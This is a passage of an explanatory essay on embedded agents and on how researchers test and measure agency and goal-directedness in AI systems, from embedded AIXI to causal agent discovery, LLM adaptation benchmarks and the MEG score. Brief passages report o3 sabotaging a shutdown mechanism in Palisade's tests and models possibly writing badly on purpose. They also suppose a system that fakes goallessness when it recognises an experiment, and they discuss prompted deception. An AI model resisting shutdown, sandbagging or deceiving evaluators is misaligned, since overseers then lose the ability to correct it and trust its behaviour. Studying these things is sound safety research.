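AIXI has the same difficulty with other agents. Its hypotheses cover only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. AIXI's own choices do not meet this condition, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. The usual theorem that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the truth therefore does not apply, because it requires the true world to be among the hypotheses.

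Adding the missing agent to the list does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of policies the other might follow, and Ann's best policy is missing from Bob's list. Once Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best policy may change too. His new policy may be missing from Ann's list, and if she adds it, her best policy may also change. They need lists that already contain the best policies of players who use those same lists.

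Researchers found such a list in 2015 and 2016 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. The oracle avoids paradox by giving some answers at random. For example, a machine could ask whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then print 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers by tossing a fair coin, which makes the probability exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists as a mathematical object.

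*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to agents that count themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis represents a whole universe as a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The paper also constructs a second kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own overall predictions. With either oracle, the agents' hypotheses include worlds that contain these agents, so the agents' predictions about themselves and each other converge on the truth.

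An agent can act differently when it includes itself in the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose, to simplify, that the agent thinks two universes are equally likely. Each copy cooperates with 90% probability in one and 10% in the other. An agent that does not treat its own action as evidence gives its twin a 50% chance of cooperating. It expects 1 point from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects. An embedded agent treats its choice to cooperate as evidence for the cooperative universe, whose probability rises to 90%. The twin then cooperates with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the agent expects 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 points. If the agent chooses to defect, the twin's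 probability of cooperating falls to 0.18, and the agent expects 3 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.36 points. It therefore cooperates.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Its supporters will object that neither twin can affect the other's choice, and that defecting earns one more point whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues answer that this comparison treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe, when it is part of how the universe unfolds. Yet their ideal agent plans by searching through every policy it might follow, as if it could pick any of them, so it still partly treats its choice as coming from outside.

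The agent's preference for short programs favours worlds in which agents resemble one another, so nobody has to tell it that similar agents exist. If describing one complicated agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing a universe with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the standard version of this preference always links the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the world.

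The framework can also describe damage to the agent better than AIXI can. Suppose the anvil only dents the computer, which then chooses its actions at random. A program that generates the agent's actions can generate these random actions too. A universe can stop entirely, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest assigning the probability of this to a special symbol that means the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist.

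Whether the agent takes the dent into account depends on how it plans. The ideal agent ignores its predictions about its own later actions, so it plans as if it will still choose well after the blow. A simpler agent looks one step ahead and relies on those predictions for the rest, so it can foresee that it will act badly. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn to act optimally by its own beliefs, even when the true universe is among its hypotheses.

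The earlier problem with imagining other actions also returns in a new form. The agent avoids dividing by zero because it gives every action some probability. But it can still believe that departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the belief is false, much like the agent that turned left for fear of cosmic rays.

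Like AIXI, these agents are uncomputable. They must also all use the same oracle, which in effect fixes in advance how their predictions fit together. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would probably exclude the true universe from its hypotheses, and it is unclear how much of the theory would then still hold.

### An agent made of the world's own parts

A more literal approach makes the agent part of the data the environment operates on. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that was only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

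*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds more structure by requiring that the environment can run any program and that every part of it follows the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict a cell's colour two steps ahead, you need to know the colours of the 25 cells in the 5 × 5 square centred on it.

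An agent in such a world is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. If the input cells are exactly the ones that determine what happens to the internal state, the agent is mathematically equivalent to a policy that acts on an environment it can only partly observe. The standard loop therefore describes part of a larger world, once somebody has chosen which cells count as the agent.

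The agent's size now limits what it can do. Ten internal cells with two colours each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so the agent cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. Adding cells eases this limit, but the agent will always have fewer cells than the world that contains it.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. If these lengths are 1,000 bits and 200 bits, the interactivity is 800 bits. Interactivity is close to zero for an agent that repeats one action, because its behaviour is simple, and for one that acts at random, because its past does not help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an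 agent pursuing an approximate version of this goal does worse if it stops learning.

In the experiment, an agent observed only its own actions. Its score was the difference between the errors of a frozen predictor and those of a predictor that kept learning, so the agent had to keep finding behaviour that was new but learnable. Policies built from deep linear networks maintained their scores, and deeper networks scored higher. Policies built from standard nonlinear networks collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern. Both kinds of policy were ordinary neural networks rather than patterns in a grid, so the experiment tested the goal and the learning methods, not the effects of being embedded.

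The conclusion that an agent must keep learning also depends on the choice of goal. An embedded thermostat that only has to keep a room at 20 °C can do so without learning. Because the definition identifies the agent with a fixed set of cells, it would still count those cells as the agent after a collision had destroyed the pattern in them.

Each model drops a different idealisation:

| Model | What it drops | What it keeps |
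|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Knowing in advance which environment it is in | Unlimited computation and a policy outside the world |
| Joint AIXI | Treating its actions as inputs from outside the world it predicts | Unlimited computation and hypotheses that cannot contain the agent itself |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Leaving itself and similar agents out of its hypotheses | Unlimited computation and an oracle that all the agents share |
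| Computationally embedded agent | Unlimited memory and computation | A fixed boundary around the agent |

None of them solves robust delegation or subsystem alignment, and Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification among the open problems. Predicting whether a real system will protect its hardware requires a model of an agent that has limited computation and holds beliefs about its own place in the world. So far, such beliefs have been worked out in detail only for agents with unlimited computation, and the theory of limited agents includes little about them.

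## Testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects

Researchers can learn a lot about a real system without a finished theory of embedded agents. For example, they can change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it then acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) bases its definition on this method, and proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

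The definition draws on Dennett's view that agents do things for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to maximize profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change the price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water perfectly, but if somebody widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. As long as nothing changes, the rock looks as well suited to its "goal" as the firm does. Definitions based on how compactly a goal describes actual behaviour can therefore mistake the rock for an agent.

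### Adding mechanisms to a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first changes the second while all the others are held fixed. An intervention is a change made to a variable from outside the system. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle doesn't cause one, so the graph has no arrow from barometer to storm.

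In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so there is a 0.75 probability that its new position (*X*) is the one it chose. Otherwise, it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is *D* → *X* → *U*.

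This graph shows that the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but not that the mouse makes that choice in order to get it. A graph of three dominoes in a row has the same shape. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a mechanism variable, which is the rule that determines the variable's value from its causes. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's policy (*D̃*), the slipperiness of the ice (*X̃*) and how often the cheese is on each side (*Ũ*). An arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃* means the mouse's policy changes when somebody changes where the cheese usually is.

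Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't influence one another. For example, the law that relates temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. An agent's policy is an exception, because it depends on how the rest of the world works.

The arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃* seems to run backwards in time, since the mouse finds the cheese after it chooses, but repeated choices can explain it. Suppose a gambler pulls one of several levers, sees the payout and pulls again. The rule that sets the payouts affects the first payout, which affects how the gambler chooses the second time. If we leave the first round out of the graph and treat each rule as the same in both rounds, the graph has an arrow from the payout rule to the gambler's policy.

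The same reasoning separates interventions made before players settle on their policies from those made afterwards, a distinction drawn in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), on which the mechanism variables are based. The mouse can learn where the cheese is if somebody moves it for good. If somebody moves it once, after the mouse has learned, the mouse will go the wrong way, but this is no evidence that it isn't an agent.

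### The mouse example

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. The probability is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The table shows how interventions change these figures.

| What the experimenter does | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
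|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Makes the mouse slip 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Always slides the mouse to the left square | 0.10 | 0.10 | No difference |
| Always slides it left, and puts the cheese on the right 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | No difference |
| Gives the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it is | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |

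Moving the cheese swaps the two figures, so a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. It will also start going left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

If an experimenter slides the mouse to the left square whatever it chooses, its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Moving the cheese still greatly affects how often the mouse eats, but it no longer gives the mouse a reason to choose differently. If the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been choosing for the sake of the effects. A mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese by pure reflex would pass a test that only moved the cheese, but it would keep turning towards the smell even when its choices had no effect.

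If the mouse is given cheese half the time wherever it is, its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. This shows that it wanted to be in a particular square only as a way of getting the cheese.

### From experiments to a graph of decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into two algorithms. The first draws the arrows by taking two variables at a time, holding all the others fixed, changing one and checking whether the other responds. Including mechanisms, the mouse's graph has six variables, so there are 30 such checks to make, each of them under many settings of the other four variables. The algorithm then marks an arrow between two mechanisms as terminal if it passes two tests:

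1. The response continues when the experimenter cuts the variable at the arrow's start off from everything it affects. This identifies what the agent values for its own sake.
2. The response stops when the experimenter cuts the variable at the arrow's end off from everything it affects. This identifies what responds for the sake of its effects.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy passes both tests. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first, because the mouse ignores the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats.

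The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse's graph, the choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility and the position is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct graph, including which decisions belong to which agent, under five assumptions:

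1. Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected in the graph, and separate agents do not share a utility.
2. Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, after every change to a mechanism.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way. Otherwise the mouse might switch sides for no reason.
4. Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
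5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way at all.

Under weaker conditions, the method still finds every decision whose purpose is represented in the graph, if the experimenter can change which choice is best and the agent can respond. But it may also label some things as decisions when they are not.

One practical use of this test is to check claims about safety. Critics worry that online recommender systems push users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The ordinary causal graph suggested that such a system would have no incentive to change users' opinions.

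Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers build it from records of past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the records, then the model, and then what the system recommends. The system therefore adapts to how it influences its users, which the graph without mechanisms does not show.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and the processes that made them

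A thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires its heater to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A policy that no longer learns generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy. Butlin, by contrast, counts such a policy as an agent.

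In his critique of *Discovering agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems, so it is strange to count a system together with its history as an agent. Including the history also makes it too easy to qualify as an agent. A hammer would have a different shape if nails were different, but the designer does all the adapting, so it would be odd to call the hammer and its design process an agent. Training is a more interesting case because nobody chooses the policy's individual actions, so the training process best explains why they serve a goal.

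It matters for safety whether a system can adapt while in use or only through further training. A frozen policy may be dangerous in the situations its training prepared it for, but it cannot work out a way around people who respond in a new way, though it might if it were trained further. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, proposes measuring how quickly different kinds of adaptation happen. For example, a person who feels cold can quickly put on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

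Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, wrote in the comments on Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022) that a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He called systems that can adapt by themselves "proper agents", and suggested that humans qualify but ants probably don't. He described these thoughts as half developed.

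### Language models that adapt while their weights stay fixed

A language model's policy can still change after training ends, so the verdict on frozen policies doesn't by itself imply that the model stops being an agent. Developers usually stop changing the weights after training, but the policy also depends on the context, the text the model is working from. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy as π_θ(· | *c*), where θ is the weights and *c* is the context. Suppose a model controls the rewired heater and reads a message explaining that the heater now cools the room. The model can then switch the heater off when the room is cold, even though its weights haven't changed.

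Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as adapting because it makes different choices once it has learned about the change. By the same standard, a running conversation with a language model can be an agent even though the stored weights, which do nothing by themselves, are not. If a policy were instead defined as the complete rule that maps every possible history to an action, a language model with fixed weights would never change its policy. But the mouse might not either, since a fixed way of learning from experience also maps each history to a choice.

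Miehling and colleagues base their definition on Kenton and colleagues', but grade systems by how they adapt. A language model adapts by using its context, an advanced robot gripper by updating the numbers in its policy after failed grasps, and a person by changing strategy altogether, such as from trial and error to looking for a rule. They also claimed in 2025 that language models have only correlations between prompts and responses, not a model of what their actions cause. More recent models can discover what unfamiliar tools do by trying them, which makes that claim harder to defend.

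Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could learn without updating its weights. The model attempted 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one collection of code. When it could read records of its own earlier attempts, its average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. Updating the weights as well raised the rate only to 51.6%. This is good evidence that a model can learn about its surroundings through its context. But the surroundings stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether the model would change its behaviour if its actions began to have different effects.

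*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. It gave models software tools with meaningless names, so the models had to find out by experiment what each tool did. Between tasks, it reassigned some of the names, so the same command had a different effect. Each model attempted 20 episodes of five tasks.

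| Model | Episodes completed with fixed names | Episodes completed with changing names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 clearly passes Kenton and colleagues' informal test in this setting. GPT-5.4's result is less informative because the model rarely completed an episode even when the names stayed the same. When Toh and colleagues combined changing names with random failures and time limits, the models completed only 3% of episodes on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed none. Even successful models often searched through the tools one by one instead of working out the new names from information they already had.

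### When a system fails to adapt

A system can fail to adapt because it has no goal, because it doesn't know about the change, or because it can't find a better way to act. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the last two explanations. They took computer tasks that a model had solved and changed something its solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The goal stayed the same, and the tasks could still be solved. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

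Telling the models exactly what had changed recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, so much of the loss came from failing to detect or understand the change. But models that noticed the change often did not revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Grok-4.20 may just have been worse at finding another way to do the task, so the gap does not show that it cared less about the task.

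Training may also affect whether a system adapts. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a tool for calculating distances reports in an error message that it now requires mode 3. A model trained by reinforcement learning switches from mode 2 to mode 3, while a model trained to imitate examples ignores the message. This fits Butlin's view that learning from consequences matters for agency, but one example of each kind of training is weak evidence of a general difference between them.

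A system's failure to adapt is also only weak evidence that it is safe. A capable system that recognised the experiment might carry on as before to make the researchers think it had no goal.

### Finding out which goal a system has

The same method can test whether a system has a particular goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, they told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that was either high or low in that model's ranking.

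If their preferences guided their writing, the models should have written better when an outcome they preferred was at stake. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake for each version chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could vary their effort, since the judges preferred the version written under instructions to try hard 76.8% of the time. The 51.2% result is therefore good evidence that the preferences did not guide the models' writing, though they might still guide other kinds of action.

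When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work over work written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time. The models may have written badly to prevent the harm. Alternatively, the mention of something harmful may have made their writing worse, regardless of what winning would do. Researchers could test which explanation is right by making the outcome independent of the writing, for instance by telling the models that a lottery would decide the winner. If the models still wrote worse, they would not be doing so to prevent the harm.

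A similar experiment would help interpret Palisade Research's shutdown tests. If o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism just as often after learning that the mechanism was already disconnected, it would not be doing so to keep running.

Even a clear result would not show where the goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that if researchers write an objective into a prompt and the model then deceives people to achieve it, the prompt can fully explain the deception. The paper reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and finds that no existing experiment on deception establishes such behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require the objective to be the system's own. The source of a goal matters in practice because developers can remove a prompted goal by deleting the prompt, but a goal from training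 may appear in any conversation.

### Choosing the variables

The algorithms can find only what the modeller has put in the graph. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its utility. The thermometer itself becomes a decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels depend on the frame, as Abel and colleagues later argued for agency in general.

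The number of agents the method finds can also depend on how detailed the graph is. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will earn and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The method finds two agents in a detailed graph of this system, but only one in a graph that leaves out the critic. Kenton expects the level of detail to affect how many agents the method finds but not whether it finds any, although he has no proof of this.

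Ryan Carey, who worked on earlier causal models of incentives, objected in the comments on Kenton's post that the method also requires somebody to decide which parts of a physical system count as its policy. He thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt answered that repetition provides a natural division, because events happen within a round and mechanisms stay the same from round to round. This works well for mice and levers, but Leventov points out that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event. A language model can do the same after reading one message, which makes it unclear where one round ends and the next begins.

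The assumption about how agents' decisions and utilities connect fails in two kinds of case. If a person and a robot have exactly the same utility, the second algorithm counts them as one agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent that influences outcomes only through how others respond to it. Suppose a manager decides which of two tasks will earn a bonus, and a worker who knows the manager's usual rule picks a task. The manager benefits only through the worker's response to the rule, but the algorithm holds the worker's policy fixed while testing the manager, so it doesn't identify the manager as an agent. This is a serious gap for safety because an AI system could do much of its harm by changing what people have reason to do.

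Leventov also doubts that the method can be used to discover agents from data, since experimenters often can't change a mechanism directly. Everitt replied that the experiment needs to be possible only in principle, and that its main value is to make informal arguments precise. That is a more modest aim than the paper's, which describes the algorithms as a way to find agents in real systems. But experiments are much easier with software, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times, erase its memory between runs and change one effect at a time.

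### Imperfect agents

Earlier models of games assumed that either every player knows about an intervention or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows each player to know about some interventions and not others. This would suit a test in which an AI agent knows that its overseer's password has changed but the overseer doesn't know that the agent knows.

The best choice can also depend on which decision theory an agent follows, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the differences between decision theories using graphs with mechanism variables. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of the researchers behind the original definition, also lists *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024). This paper defines intention in causal models and connects it to a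 behavioural test that researchers can apply to language models.

No real system always makes the best choice, so MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, and to how many different changes. One measure of how well it adapts is regret, the difference between the best possible result and the actual one.

Suppose the cheese moves from right to left. The best policy now wins 70% of the time, while a mouse that keeps going right wins 30% of the time, so its regret is 0.4 per round. A mouse that chooses at random wins half the time, so its regret is 0.2 per round. A mouse that takes ten rounds to discover the change and then goes left loses about four pieces of cheese over those ten rounds and none afterward.

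MacDermott and colleagues also consider how many different goals a system can adapt to, because a system that people can redirect to a new goal is more general than one that can pursue only its original goal. Low regret across many changes is also evidence about what a system has learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, one can recover a causal model of the environment from the choices of a system with low regret.

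## Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

Changing the effects of a system's actions can show that it responds to those effects. It is harder to find out which goal the system has and how much of its behaviour that goal explains, because any behaviour fits more than one goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a function that is always zero, which fits anything a system does. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng described this problem around 2000 in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

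Other useless goals fit the observed behaviour too closely, like the utility function that the Breaker tailored to the stone. The zero function predicts no particular behaviour, and the tailored function only describes behaviour we have already seen. Researchers therefore have to restrict which goals count when they measure goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing a goal explains behaviour.

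### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by comparing two ways of predicting a system. A device description states how the system reacts to each input, while an agent description specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best serves that goal. The paper restricts goals to a short list or, in a more general version, gives complicated goals less weight.

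A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and the goal "reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat the room if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Orseau and colleagues therefore think the intentional stance suits the network even when it only reacts to the board and does not search ahead.

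If both kinds of description are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. This makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices.

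The probabilities in both descriptions change as the triangle moves. In a new situation, the device description gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move whenever that situation returns, that move's probability rises to 2/5, then 1/2. The agent description initially gives the best move towards a goal a probability of 1/2, which rises to 2/3, then 3/4, if the triangle keeps making the best move.

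Suppose the triangle makes four moves, each in a new situation and each the only best move towards the red balloon. The probability of these moves is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 under the device description and 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5 if the triangle's goal is to reach the red balloon. That goal is one of four equally likely goals, so the probability under the agent description as a whole is at least 1/20. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then at least 93%. If all four moves happen in the same situation, as when the triangle crosses an empty floor in a straight line, their probability under the device description is 1/35, and this minimum falls to 64%.

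The table shows the results for six paths. Each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the whole path's probability under a description. A lower penalty is better, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less likely under that description.

| Path | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
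| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path counts as stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it is longer and the balloon is harder to reach. The result for the path with two destinations depends on allowing the goal to change along the way. If the goal must stay fixed, the agent penalty is 92.1 and the device description is better. The wall-follower might also have looked more like an agent if "stay clear of walls" had been on the list of goals.

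The random path shows a weakness in the method. Guessing all four moves with equal probability would give a penalty of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is lower than the penalty for either description. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that one of the two descriptions is right.

In the general version, every computer program is a possible device, and shorter programs get more weight, as in AIXI. But a device program can itself contain a planner and a goal, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of the planner, which is fixed however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But almost everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the time agent descriptions spend on planning. They propose to compensate by penalising the length of the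 goal twice, but the behaviour does not determine how large this penalty should be.

### How far two objections hold

Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, describing its choice takes one bit, and no goal can shorten that description.

Repetition alone doesn't distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the mouse goes right ten times in the same situation, and the only possible goals are to get the cheese or to avoid it. By the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, the agent and device descriptions both give the whole run a probability of 1/11. But if the mouse chooses the exit that leads to the cheese in ten different mazes, a device that has to learn each maze separately gives the run a probability of only 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The agent description still gives it 1/11, which is about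 93 times as high. The objection is therefore right about simple settings but weaker when one goal predicts many different actions.

The size of this advantage also depends on what the device can sense. If it can smell whether the cheese is to the left or right, it has only two reactions to learn. With five mazes of each kind, the agent description leads by only about 3 to 1.

Their other objection concerns accidental success. A recording of a driver's steering, replayed on the same empty streets, is a better example of it than the rock that blocks a pipe, because the rock's device description, "It stays the same size", is so short that a goal can hardly improve on it. The car turns correctly at every junction, and its destination predicts the turns better than a list of reactions does. It would look like an agent until somebody closed a road and it failed to reroute. Researchers could answer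 the objection by collecting behaviour before and after such changes, which would combine this method with the causal test.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Instead of comparing a goal with a mechanical description, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare it with pure chance. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's decisions better than random guessing. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The calculation has four steps:

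1. Choose a utility function and the decisions to explain.
2. For each level of average utility that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score of a guess that treats all options as equally likely.

In symbols,

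MEG(π) = max(π′) E_π [ Σ(*D*) ( log₂ π′(*D* | *o*) − log₂ (1/*n*) ) ],

where π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, *D* is a decision, *o* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, the policies from step 2 have the form

π′(*a* | *o*) = exp(β*U*(*a*, *o*)) / Σ(*a′*) exp(β*U*(*a′*, *o*)),

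where *U*(*a*, *o*) is the expected utility of option *a* and the sum covers all the options. The number β expresses how reliably the policy picks better options. It picks at random when β is 0 and always picks the best option as β approaches infinity.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Random guessing assigns each move probability 1/2, for a score of log₂(1/2) = −1.

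- **A mouse that always gets the cheese.** The best π′ predicts every move with certainty and scores log₂ 1 = 0, so MEG is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.
- **A mouse that gets it 80% of the time.** The best π′ has β = ln 2, which gives the better move a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. It scores 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, so MEG is about 0.28 bits.
- **A mouse that gets it half the time.** Nothing predicts its moves better than guessing, so MEG is 0.
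- **A mouse that always avoids it.** A negative β predicts every move, so MEG is again 1 bit.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit becomes 0.69 and 0.28 bits becomes 0.19. The result for the last mouse is intended, because consistently avoiding cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently getting it. To distinguish the two, one can give a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

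Under MEG, the zero function always scores 0. It gives every outcome the same utility, so every policy reaches the same average utility, and the most random of those policies is pure guessing. A goal that the system cannot affect also scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy.

Researchers can exclude tailor-made goals by allowing only utility functions that depend on chosen features of the world, such as where the mouse ends up, and not on actions. If utilities could depend directly on actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so measuring how goal-directed it is towards that text would reveal little. If the system follows a user's instructions, the features must also include those instructions, since an obedient assistant could otherwise appear to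 have no goal.

The score measures evidence, so it grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time over ten separate trials scores 2.8 bits, more than a mouse that makes a single perfect choice. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect next week's profits only through the state of the business tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's profits. Safety researchers may therefore be able to find evidence of a long-term plan before it unfolds. But for the same reason, a high score for tomorrow's state cannot show whether the system values that state for itself or only as a means.

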